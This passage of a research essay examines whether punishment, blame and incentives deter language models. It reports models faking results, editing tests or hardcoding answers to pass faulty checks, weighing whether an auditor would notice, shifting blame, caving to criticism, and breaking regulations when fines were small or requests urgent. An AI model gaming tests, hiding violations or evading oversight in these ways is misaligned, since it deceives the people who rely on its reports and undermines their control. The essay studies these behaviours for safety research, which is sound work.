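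This complicates the comparison with human blame. The fine at the day-care centres may have done harm by making lateness seem permissible. In inoculation prompting, developers deliberately make an act seem permissible so that the model does not take the act as a sign of how to behave in general. In both cases, how the learner interprets the act can matter as much as the reward or penalty for it.

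### Rewarding an admission

Penalties also affect what a model reports about its own conduct. According to OpenAI, the most common deceptions at the time of GPT-5 were simple, such as pretending to have finished a task. The company says it trained GPT-5 to acknowledge its limits or ask for clarification when a task was impossibly large or too vague.

Giving the whole answer a single score can discourage a model from admitting that it faked a result. Suppose a model earns one point for a finished task, but a grader notices a faked result 20% of the time and gives it zero points. A model that fakes the result and keeps quiet earns 0.8 points on average. If it admits the fake, it earns nothing, so training will discourage admissions. Punishing pilots for the errors they report discourages reporting in the same way.

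OpenAI's "confessions" training separates the reward for admitting a fault from the reward for the task. This might help because even a model that cheated then scores higher by reporting it honestly. Suppose the model answers first and then reports on what it did. A second grader gives one point for an accurate report, and the report can't change the first score. The model that faked its result still earns an average of 0.8 points for the task, and earns another point if it admits the fake.

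The second grader must reward the model's report for accuracy. If it rewarded every admission, the model could learn to report faults it hadn't committed. The grader therefore needs some way to find out what happened, at least during training. A developer could set tasks in which faults are easy to verify, but would then have to test whether the model reports faults just as accurately when nobody can check them.

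This separation does not by itself deter cheating, because a model that cheats still keeps its 0.8 points. As with protected reporting in aviation, the benefit depends on what people do with the information. They could correct the reward function that rewarded faking, or warn the user not to rely on the answer. If they used the model's admissions to take away its task points, they would restore its original reason not to admit cheating.

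### What models learn from stories about AI

A model first learns about misconduct from the text it is trained to predict, before it receives any reward or penalty. News reports, research papers and science fiction describe AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. Such text might deter a later model from misbehaving or teach it to imitate those systems.

Tice and colleagues tested the influence of such text by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. For one model, these documents described AI systems that misbehaved in high-stakes situations, and for the other, they described systems that behaved well in similar situations.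 The documents included news articles, lectures and film plots.

The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Some of the scenarios matched the invented documents, while others came from textbook material that the documents did not cover. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

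| Training text | Scenarios matching the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The extra bad examples had a modest effect that did not extend to the other scenarios, perhaps because ordinary web text already contained plenty of them.

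Developers normally follow this first stage with further training to make a model helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the scenarios that matched the documents, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The harm persisted in other versions of the experiment, where the bad examples came near the end of the first stage.

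These are small models by current standards, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task. The further training did not include the kinds of reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. Good examples also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained them on narrowly unsafe material. A model trained on many stories about honest machines can apparently still learn dishonesty from later training.

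The experiment gives some support to the worry that a newspaper story about a reckless car could encourage recklessness in later models. No single story would matter much, though, since Tice and colleagues added millions of documents, with an average of nearly 3,000 of each kind for every matching scenario. A steady supply of reports about cars that stopped, and why they stopped, might do more good than the same number of outraged stories. Many of the good examples in the experiment similarly showed an AI system considering the harmful action and deciding against it.

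But the good examples describe systems that behave well, not systems punished for behaving badly, so their success is evidence for learning by example and not for deterrence. To test deterrence, researchers could train one model on stories in which the car that cuts across the crossing loses its licence to operate, and another on the same stories except that nothing happens to the car. They could then describe two streets to each model, one with cameras and one without. If the stories of punishment made the model more careful only on the street with cameras, it would have learned to avoid getting caught. If they made it equally careful on both, it would be more likely to have learned that people disapprove of such driving.

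## Experiments on language models that are criticised, threatened or fined

Once a developer has frozen a model's weights, blame can influence the model only through its context, either directly or through notes that software saves and reloads. This makes experiments easy to run, because a researcher can ask the same question thousands of times, with and without a threat, and the model starts afresh each time.

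### Threats, tips and insults

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. They used 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, and asked each question 25 times with each of nine prompts. One prompt contained only the question. Others added a threat to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy, or an offer to tip it a thousand or a trillion dollars. Another was an email saying that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials.

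On average, the threats and tips made almost no difference. On the science questions, only 5 of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, and on the engineering questions, 10 of 40 were. The shutdown email lowered both Gemini models' engineering scores, but only because they often discussed the email instead of answering the question. A story about a mother's cancer treatment and a billion-dollar payment raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's engineering score by nearly 10 percentage points. No other prompt produced a notable improvement in any model.

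Scores on single questions varied much more. Changing the prompt could raise a model's score on one question by 36 points or lower it by 35, and Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions would benefit. Some of these differences may be due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 trials has a standard error of about 14 points, so a few very large differences should appear among thousands of comparisons. A single better answer after a threat is therefore very weak evidence that the threat helped.

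Rude wording also has small effects. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 questions in five tones. ChatGPT-4o scored 84.8% with the rudest version and 80.8% with the politest, a difference of two questions. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger test, in which GPT-4o answered 570 questions ten times in each tone. It scored 89.04% with rude prompts and 88.70% with polite ones. That gap is smaller than the usual variation between runs in the same tone.

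Other models may do slightly worse when users are rude. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), very rude prompts produced lower accuracy than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons across GPT, Gemini and Llama models. Few of the differences were statistically significant, and none of Gemini's were. Another paper titled *Mind Your Tone* (2026) cites an older test of ChatGPT 4 at eight levels of politeness. The worst score, 73.86, and the best, 79.09, came from neighbouring levels, which suggests something other than politeness made the difference.

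All of these experiments measure whether a model answers exam questions correctly, so they provide little evidence about deterrence. A threat can change only what an agent chooses to do, and a model that doesn't know the physics isn't choosing to get it wrong. Nobody can carry out a threat to punch a model, either. Testing deterrence requires giving the model a rule it can follow and a reason to break it.

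### How models reply to criticism

When a user tells a model that its answer is wrong, the model may correct a real error. It may also abandon a right answer, apologise without changing anything, or refer the user to someone else. Earlier research focused on whether models changed their answers. In 2024, Laban and colleagues found that models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?", and that their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

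In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models on facts, explanations and advice, with objections that ranged from mild doubt to "That's completely false". They used another model to classify 32,340 replies. The models agreed with the user, praised them or apologised in 85% of replies, but kept their original claim in 65%. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and the models kept their claim in 59% of those. They dropped their claim in 15% of all replies and replaced it with a different one in only 1.5%.

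An apology is therefore weak evidence that a model has changed its answer. It may still be appropriate, because a model can be polite and correct by apologising and repeating a true statement. After a challenge to their health advice, models deferred to someone else in 57% of replies, often by recommending a doctor. This could be avoidance of the objection, but it could also be good advice.

Models also differed in how often they abandoned their claims. GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40%.

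Whether criticism makes a model's answers more accurate depends on what the criticism contains. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges with no content lead models to abandon correct answers but do not help them fix wrong ones. This makes sense, because "that's wrong" pushes a model to change its answer without telling it the right one.

A rebuttal that argues for a different answer helps more, but it also leads models to give up right answers. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), a casual but confident rebuttal persuaded models 84.5% of the time. They gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 17.1 percentage points. If half of the original answers were right, the models would have given up 93% of the wrong answers and 76% of the right ones. Rebuttals with full reasoning were better at getting models to drop wrong answers but keep right ones than those with only partial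 reasoning or just an answer.

A transcript in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) shows that a model may change its answer after only a mild objection. Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether a number would be above or below 93.5 after 54 rounds of a simple program, and it correctly answered below. When the user claimed to be fairly confident that this was wrong, the model said it had recalculated, showed no calculation, and gave the opposite answer. In another transcript, the same kind of objection led Claude Sonnet 4.6 from a wrong answer to the right one.

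Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview can be both stubborn and easily swayed. They could measure a model's confidence without leaving it any memory of its first judgement, which is impossible with people. Having already chosen an answer made the models more confident in it, but they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. Writing out their reasoning helps models resist unjustified pressure, and *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that it protects correct answers more than incorrect ones. Models that reasoned still abandoned some correct answers.

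A record of a mistake can make a small model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small agents whose call to a piece of software had just failed. Quoting the failed call back to them made them slightly more likely to write it again, and telling them not to repeat it did not help. Any model that continues text by following patterns in its context runs this risk, because a scolding that describes the offence in detail also gives the model an example of it.

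### After the session ends

Even when a model accepts criticism, it usually does not retain it after the session ends. For *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch asked six AI systems to write messages justifying digital abuse, such as tracking a partner without consent. Four systems refused fewer than 1% of requests, while ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most. When a system complied, the researchers told it in the same conversation that its message was harmful and cited the European Union's directive on violence against women.

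The systems acknowledged the criticism, but when Lyu and colleagues repeated the requests in new sessions, on the same day and a week later, 96% to 100% of the requests produced harmful messages again. Their preprint has not yet passed peer review, but the result is what one would expect from models with frozen weights.

### Knowing a rule and breaking it

Altehenger and Menges predicted that a machine that had learned a lesson would act on it, without human weakness of will, and that a well-programmed one would not shift the blame. Ozer and Nti (2026) provide evidence on both predictions in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They first gave seven models written dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped. When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas.

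Ozer and Nti then gave the models 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so a program that followed the specification could not pass all five. For example, a program for recognising palindromes was supposed to ignore punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers told the models to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, and also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed.

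Each model attempted every task with and without a note saying that a human auditor would review every file it changed. The table shows how often the models cheated, either by editing the tests or by writing a program to pass the faulty test. It also shows how often the models that cheated gave the user a clear explanation of the conflict.

| Model | Cheated without auditor note | Cheated with auditor note | Cheats clearly explained |
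|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 29% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, but then cheated in 86% of the programming tasks. Half of the dilemmas asked it to imagine human impulses such as stress and fear, and it gave mainly moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals in that half.

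The models' cheating looks like weakness of will, as when a driver texts at the wheel, except that the driver has no competing instruction. The models had a rule about the specification and a separate goal of passing the tests. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority and that the model should report any conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Much of the earlier cheating may therefore have come from how the models ranked the two instructions.

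That explanation doesn't cover everything. In the cases of cheating, the models' reasoning acknowledged the conflict 97% of the time and described their own approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating 34% of the time. In 35% of the cases, the reasoning considered whether a grader or auditor would notice, which a model that sincerely treated passing the tests as the priority would have little reason to do.

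The prediction about blame-shifting also fails for some models. When prompted to imagine human impulses, the models chose the shortcut in 64 of 700 dilemmas and made many of the excuses that criminologists have recorded among offenders. They denied responsibility in 98% of those cases and criticised whoever had set or checked the task in 31%. These answers could be role-play, since the prompt had asked the models to imagine being stressed and afraid. The programming tasks included no such request, but Qwen3.7-Plus still justified one cheat by calling the specification "misleading/wrong".

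Altehenger and Menges could reply that these systems were not well programmed. The results for the two Claude models give some support to that reply, since both models reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 attempts. Kimi K3 cheated often but disclosed every violation at least partly. Ozer and Nti acknowledge that Claude helped write their code, and published the transcripts for others to check. The results suggest that candour and self-control depend on how developers train a model, and do not come simply from being a machine.

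### When pressure makes conduct worse

Before collecting the programming results, Ozer and Nti registered predictions that pressure would increase cheating and that the auditor note would reduce it. Both effects went in the predicted direction, but neither remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They added Kimi and Gemini later, so the large drop in Kimi's cheating was not part of the registered test.

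An exploratory analysis separated the effects of two kinds of pressure on the three models that cheated in the original test. A history of failure and criticism raised their rate of cheating from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown left it almost unchanged at 67%. If the finding holds up, it would parallel Waller's and Pickard's complaints about blame, since criticism made the models behave worse when they had no honest way to succeed.

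DeepSeek and Qwen cheated about as often with the auditor note as without it, but with it they mentioned possible detection much more often in their reasoning. In one case, the prospect of review led Qwen to prepare a defence for editing a test. It reasoned that a human auditor would understand why.

Ozer and Nti also measured how pressure affected patience, using 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. Under the usual formula, a sum *A* that arrives in *D* days is worth *A*/(1 + *kD*) today, so a higher *k* means greater impatience. A person who values 11 dollars today and 30 dollars in a week equally has a *k* of about 0.25. The models were initially very patient, with a median *k* between 0.0003 and 0.006.

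Telling the models that they were under pressure multiplied *k* by 2.8 in a new session, and by 12.6 when the same sentence followed their earlier answers to the same questions. Ozer and Nti conclude that models take a repeated question as a request for a different answer. In experiments on blame, a model that behaves differently after criticism may therefore be responding mainly to the repetition.

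### Desperation and stipulated pain

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found patterns of activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts, including desperation. Activations are the intermediate numbers a language model computes as it processes text. In a programming test, the model failed several times and then took a shortcut by writing the expected answers directly into its program. The desperation pattern grew stronger in the steps before this.

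The researchers then altered the activations directly, without changing the weights. Strengthening the desperation pattern raised the rate of shortcuts from 5% to 70%, and suppressing it brought the rate close to zero. The pattern therefore helps cause the shortcuts. It could explain why repeated criticism might increase cheating, although Ozer and Nti did not measure activations in their models.

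None of this shows that the model feels desperate. A program that predicts human writing needs some way to represent desperation, because desperate characters act differently from calm ones. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits. Such a model might develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology, and this could work the same way whether or not the model felt anything.

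*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would give up points to avoid pain. The researchers told models to maximise their points in a game, but said that the highest-scoring choice would bring a pain penalty, and they varied its stated intensity. They only described the pain and did nothing to the models that could have hurt them.

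Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each stopped maximising points in most responses to at least one trade-off once the stated pain or pleasure passed some threshold. In the deterrence formula, the described pain worked like a sanction that eventually outweighed the gain. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at any intensity, but generally chose points over pleasure.

A creature that felt pain might make such trade-offs, but so might a program trained on many descriptions of people making them. The choices show that a described penalty can influence what a model does, but not that the model would mind the penalty. If a model ignored the pain in the game, that wouldn't prove it could feel nothing either.

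### Fines, audits and news of other companies

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested fines more directly. They gave each of twelve models the role of a company's purchasing assistant, told it to be conscious of cost, and asked it to choose a supplier of printer toner. A state regulation on purchases over 1,000 dollars concerned suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged 5,200 dollars, while the cheapest uncertified one charged 2,800 and delivered faster, so breaking the rule saved the company 2,400 dollars.

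Some prompts said nothing about enforcement, while others described a fine and how likely an audit was. The models saw only words such as "unlikely", but the researchers assigned approximate probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to them. The company would keep its savings even if it were caught, so Becker's version of the condition applies, and the violation pays when *g* − *qF* is above zero:

| Audit | Fine *F* | Expected fine *qF* | Net gain from violation |
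|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely but possible | 2,400 | 480 | 1,920 |
| Possible | 4,800 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Likely | 7,200 | 5,760 | −3,360 |

(Fines and gains are in dollars.)

Ten of the twelve models always complied when the prompt included the regulation's requirement to use certified suppliers but did not mention a fine. Adding the small fine cut compliance from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, while five models stayed at 100%. With the large fine, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100%.

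The small fine did more damage when the prompt merely reported that a regulation existed. Compliance fell in half of the models, including these five:

| Model | No fine mentioned | Small fine, audit unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 81% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 60% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 10% |

Each figure comes from at most 25 trials and could easily be off by 10 points, but most of these drops are much larger. Okamoto and colleagues compare them to the Israeli day-care centres, where parents began to treat a fine as the price of neglecting a duty. The models may also have responded to information about enforcement. A prompt with no mention of fines leaves open the possibility of a serious penalty, whereas the small-fine prompt rules it out and describes audits as unlikely. Gneezy and Rustichini considered a similar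 explanation for the parents' behaviour.

The experiment can't show whether models respond more to the chance of detection or to the size of the fine, because the two rose together. In the human research, certainty matters more than severity. An experiment that varied one and kept the other fixed would allow a better comparison with that finding.

News in the prompt that a peer company had been fined raised Grok's compliance under weak enforcement from 8% to 92%, and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to general deterrence, although the effect lasts only while the news is in the context. GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model, barely responded. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance significantly in only two models.

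A deadline was the most effective way to get the models to break the rule. When an employee said the purchase was urgent, compliance under the small fine fell to 9% or less in every model. Telling the models to obey the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5. Okamoto and colleagues therefore recommend sending rushed requests to a human reviewer. Software that blocks illegal purchases, like the checks Blycha and colleagues propose, would be another safeguard.

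Models sometimes corrected themselves when an employee simply asked them to double-check their choice. Most models kept a choice that followed the rule 80% to 100% of the time, and models that had broken the rule often switched. This contrasts with the finding that empty challenges lead models to abandon correct answers without fixing wrong ones. One possible reason is that the regulation was still in the context, so a model could find its mistake by rechecking.

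In these experiments the company would have paid the fine, and the models had no money of their own. They took the fine into account because they had been instructed to keep the company's costs down. This fits Arbel and colleagues' argument that a sanction can influence an agent by hindering whatever goal it has. It also supports Kolt's point that an agent with no interest in money has no reason of its own to avoid a fine.

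### Groups of models that can punish one another

People usually contribute more in public goods games when they have the option to punish. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave Herrmann and colleagues' version of the game to groups of four Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Punishment raised last-round contributions by about 12 of each player's 20 tokens in the human studies Teo uses for comparison, but lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens among the models.

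The models also punished in ways that made little sense for enforcing cooperation. At three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment. In people, such antisocial punishment is partly revenge, but models that had been punished were no more likely to punish others in the next round. Some targeted generous players in the first round, before anyone had punished them. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, as people in Boston and Melbourne did.

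This evidence is limited. Teo's paper is a working draft about one family of older models, and the program that read their answers counted any punishment it couldn't parse as zero. Punishment can deter only an agent that expects it, and the prompts Teo reproduces for the contribution decision don't mention it. If the models received no other warning, they could learn about punishment only from their lower earnings.

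More capable models do not necessarily cooperate better. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models chose each round between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Models trained to reason at length tended to free-ride, keeping their own tokens while benefiting from what others contributed. Players may be tempted to free-ride on sanctions too, because each unit of punishment or reward costs a token and a selfish player would rather leave enforcement to others.

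An apology can also restore cooperation among people, especially if the wrongdoer pays for the harm. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), model agents could apologise to another agent and transfer compensation before their next move. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, compensation was often followed by cooperation from both sides. But some agents apologised and paid, then acted selfishly again, and others cooperated afterwards without getting cooperation in return. An agent deciding whether to trust another should therefore look at how the other behaved after previous apologies.

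A reputation system would record this, but Teo's game could not test one properly because players saw one another's contributions only anonymously. In a proper test, agents could identify past partners, choose whom to deal with and see whether others had cheated them. The test would also need to vary how hard it is to get a new identity.

### Incentives or familiar stories

Language models are trained on text about fines, public goods games and people who fear prison, so a model could behave as if a sanction had deterred it because it is continuing a familiar kind of story. In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated citizens committed more crimes when told that offenders rarely got into trouble, and none in any of the three scenarios when told that serious consequences were likely. The models may have weighed the consequences, or they may have reproduced how people usually behave in such situations.

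Teo varied the length of the public goods game to test whether models reason about their position in a game or only recognise what kind of game it is. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known last round. Players have more reason to cooperate when they expect to meet the same partners again, but a player who reasons this way should also contribute less in the last round, as people usually do. The largest model generally kept contributing the same amount even when the prompt announced the final round. Teo concludes that it recognised the kind of game but did not work out what to do from its position in it.

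Larger models may reason further. Teo cites a study by Affonso that had 25 models play 38 games and found that they stopped cooperating in the last round of a finite game. But the models could have been repeating familiar text, because the argument for defecting in the last round is standard in game theory textbooks.

The toner experiment could be a better test if researchers changed the numbers so that the wording suggested one choice and the arithmetic another. Suppose an audit is still unlikely, with a probability of 0.2, but the fine is 20,000 dollars. The expected fine is then 4,000 dollars, more than the 2,400 dollars saved, so a model that calculates should obey the rule, while one that follows the usual story about weak enforcement might still break it. The researchers could then state the probability as a number and raise the fine in small steps. It would be good evidence that the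 model was responding to the incentive if its behaviour changed near 12,000 dollars, where the expected fine equals the saving, and if that threshold moved as expected when the prices changed.

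## Surveys on whom people blame when an AI system causes harm

Even if blame has no effect on a machine, it may affect the people who build and use the machine, provided they are blamed. A company has less reason to be careful if the public blames its software instead. To study whom people blame, psychologists have mostly given participants short stories, called *vignettes*, in which an AI system causes harm, and asked them to rate how much each party is to blame.

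### How much a robot has to understand

Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, told 347 Americans about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company. In the story, Jarvis uses a new fertiliser despite being aware of a 20% chance that it will pollute the groundwater. Each participant read about one of three versions of the robot. The simplest had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more sophisticated version had all of these concepts, could use language and could form hypotheses about what people think. The most sophisticated also had something like emotions, and had learned the concept of "distress", for example, from having a low battery.

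Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and were much less willing to say it knew that it was putting people's health at risk. Neither the imitation emotions nor the outcome affected blame, although many people fell ill in half of the stories and nobody did in the other half. Participants apparently wanted a robot to understand harm before they blamed it, but did not require it to be able to suffer, which Sparrow thought was necessary for punishment.

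Kneer and Stuart also conclude, on weaker evidence, that a more sophisticated robot draws blame away from the company that uses it. Blame for the company fell slightly, but a difference of that size would appear by chance about one time in 18. The fall can also be explained without any shift of blame to the robot. Letting a robot choose fertiliser is a worse decision when the robot has no concept of human health, and participants did rate it as more wrong.

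### Wanting to punish without expecting it to work

People can blame a robot without wanting to punish it. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked 3,315 Americans about both in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. Each person read about an offence in medicine or war committed by an AI program, a robot or a human, acting either under supervision or fully autonomously. On a four-point scale from 0 to 3, the average wish to punish was 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Participants thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done (0.54, compared with 1.92 for the humans).

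Before reading the story, the participants who were going to judge a machine also said what punishing a machine could achieve, and whether they would give machines assets that a court can take and some physical independence, both of which legal punishment requires. The table shows their average answers on a scale from −2 to 2, and how closely each answer correlated with the punishment they later chose.

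| Belief about machines | Average answer | Correlation with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| They can learn from their wrongful actions | 0.55 | −0.02 |
| Punishment would deter them from future offences | −0.75 | 0.34 |
| Punishment would achieve retribution | −0.89 | 0.28 |
| They should have physical independence | −0.55 | 0.21 |
| They should hold assets | −0.96 | 0.11 |

Most participants wanted some punishment for machines but doubted that it would deter them. They also opposed letting machines own assets, which machines would need to pay fines or post deposits.

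The correlation for reform is practically zero, so participants who thought machines could learn were no more likely to want to punish them than those who thought they couldn't. This counts against Lima and colleagues' suggestion that people may want to punish machines in order to reform them, although reform is the only purpose in the table that participants thought achievable. Expecting deterrence was the best predictor of wanting to punish machines, but it accounts for only about 12% of the variation. The survey's question about deterrence covered only the machine itself, and some participants may have hoped to deter companies or to show other people that the act was wrong.

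People's behaviour towards computers looks more vindictive than their stated aims. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), a research review, describes an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program deceived participants and gave them an unfair share of a fund. Participants gave up some of their own money so that the computer would get less, though they later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. Fehr and Gächter's students paid to punish one another in much the same way. The review also cites studies in which people ridiculed or abused machines that broke social norms.

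Ungless and colleagues see a possible conflict between people's considered opinions and their impulses, but the two kinds of study also differ in who was harmed. Participants who lost part of a small fund to a program were wronged personally, while the survey's cases of war and medicine involved harm to other people. Either way, people's answers about why they punish machines may not reliably predict what they will do when a machine has just cheated them.

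### The retribution gap

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher argued that such reactions could cause trouble for the law. Kneer and Christen (2023) set out his argument in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*. It starts from Sparrow's claim that sometimes neither a machine nor any human is justly responsible for what the machine has done. Yet when an agent causes harm, people want to hold somebody responsible and punish them. In some cases, therefore, people will look for someone to punish when there is no fitting target. Danaher calls this a *retribution gap*.

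He fears that people might turn on a programmer who took every reasonable precaution, or that a manufacturer might deliberately steer anger towards its robots. He also fears that people may lose trust in the law if their wish for punishment often goes unsatisfied.

Surveys can test what Danaher assumes about people, though they can't settle whether a machine or its programmer really is responsible. Kneer and Christen gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story about the bombing of surrendering soldiers. A general had sent the pilot to attack a factory, and the pilot was either a man called Woods or an AI system called EMEX2. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

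Respondents held the human pilot more responsible than the machine, by about 0.9 of a standard deviation. But the machine's average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale, so they did not find it absurd to hold a machine responsible. They also held the general more responsible when he had sent the machine rather than the human, by about 0.65 of a standard deviation. The average rating for the general and the pilot together, whether human or machine, was about the same in both versions.

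This supports part of Danaher's argument, since people did not think there was less responsibility overall because a machine had dropped the bomb. It also suggests that they can usually find a human to hold responsible. They shifted the missing responsibility to the general, which is good for deterrence if he could have prevented the attack but unjust if he could not. However, Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility, not punishment, and they acknowledge that the evidence that people are natural retributivists is mixed.

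The experiments in Eng and Yam's *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* come closer to what Danaher had in mind. Participants punished machines that did wrong, but generally felt less sense of justice afterwards than when they had punished a human. Ungless and colleagues expect a similar "satisfaction gap" in court, and doubt that punishing the developer would always close it. They quote the legal scholar Christina Mulligan's point that victims can't simply choose to get satisfaction from someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering.

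One proposed solution is to announce in advance that human commanders will answer for whatever their robots do. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* reports Danaher's concerns that a strict rule might punish commanders more than people think they deserve, and that it would be hard to apply in an organisation that divides control among many people. For deterrence, the first concern is less serious than the second. A fine can make a company more careful even if it leaves the victims unsatisfied, but not if it falls on someone who had no control.

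### Whether blaming the machine excuses anybody

People might divide a fixed amount of blame, so that blaming a machine more means blaming everyone else less. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found this pattern in the last of three studies with 628 participants in total. A human and a machine each acted independently in situations such as driving, medical care and military decisions. The more participants blamed the human, the less they blamed the machine, and vice versa. Blame depended most on who had broken a norm.

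But the human in that study worked alongside the machine and had not built it. Knowing that a driver gets less blame when the other car was a reckless robot tells us little about how much people blame the company that made the robot. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024) found that people blamed the users of autonomous cars and robot soldiers less than they blamed human drivers and soldiers who caused the same harm. The less involved the driver or soldier was, the more people blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives. The result was the same whether participants rated each party separately or divided a fixed total of blame among them, so the fixed total did not cause it.

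*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies that separate the user, the machine and the developer more clearly. Participants in Britain and the United States learned about an AI system that hacks bank accounts after an exchange with its user. They rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so they could have given everyone 100.

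| Story | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| User tells it to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| As in the second story, but the AI consists of a language model and a tool that acts on its plans | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) |

The fall in ratings of the user from 87 to 50 is reasonable, because asking for money is different from asking for a crime. The fall from 50 to 28 is harder to defend, because only the description of the machine had changed. Ratings of the user dropped again when the researchers added a developer who had failed to test the system for security risks. Ratings of the AI hardly changed, and participants thought the developer had contributed about as much to the harm as the AI had.

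Other results also suggest that people can blame a machine and its maker at the same time, rather than dividing a fixed amount of blame between them. In the 2021 survey by Lima and colleagues, making the machine fully autonomous increased the punishment people wanted for it and for the other parties, including the manufacturer, but reduced the punishment they wanted for its supervisor. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites a study in which people blamed both the automation and its designers more for a crash caused by automation than for an equally severe one caused by humans. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 participants, found that unfair or more harmful outcomes increased blame for designers and users but had little or no effect on blame for the AI.

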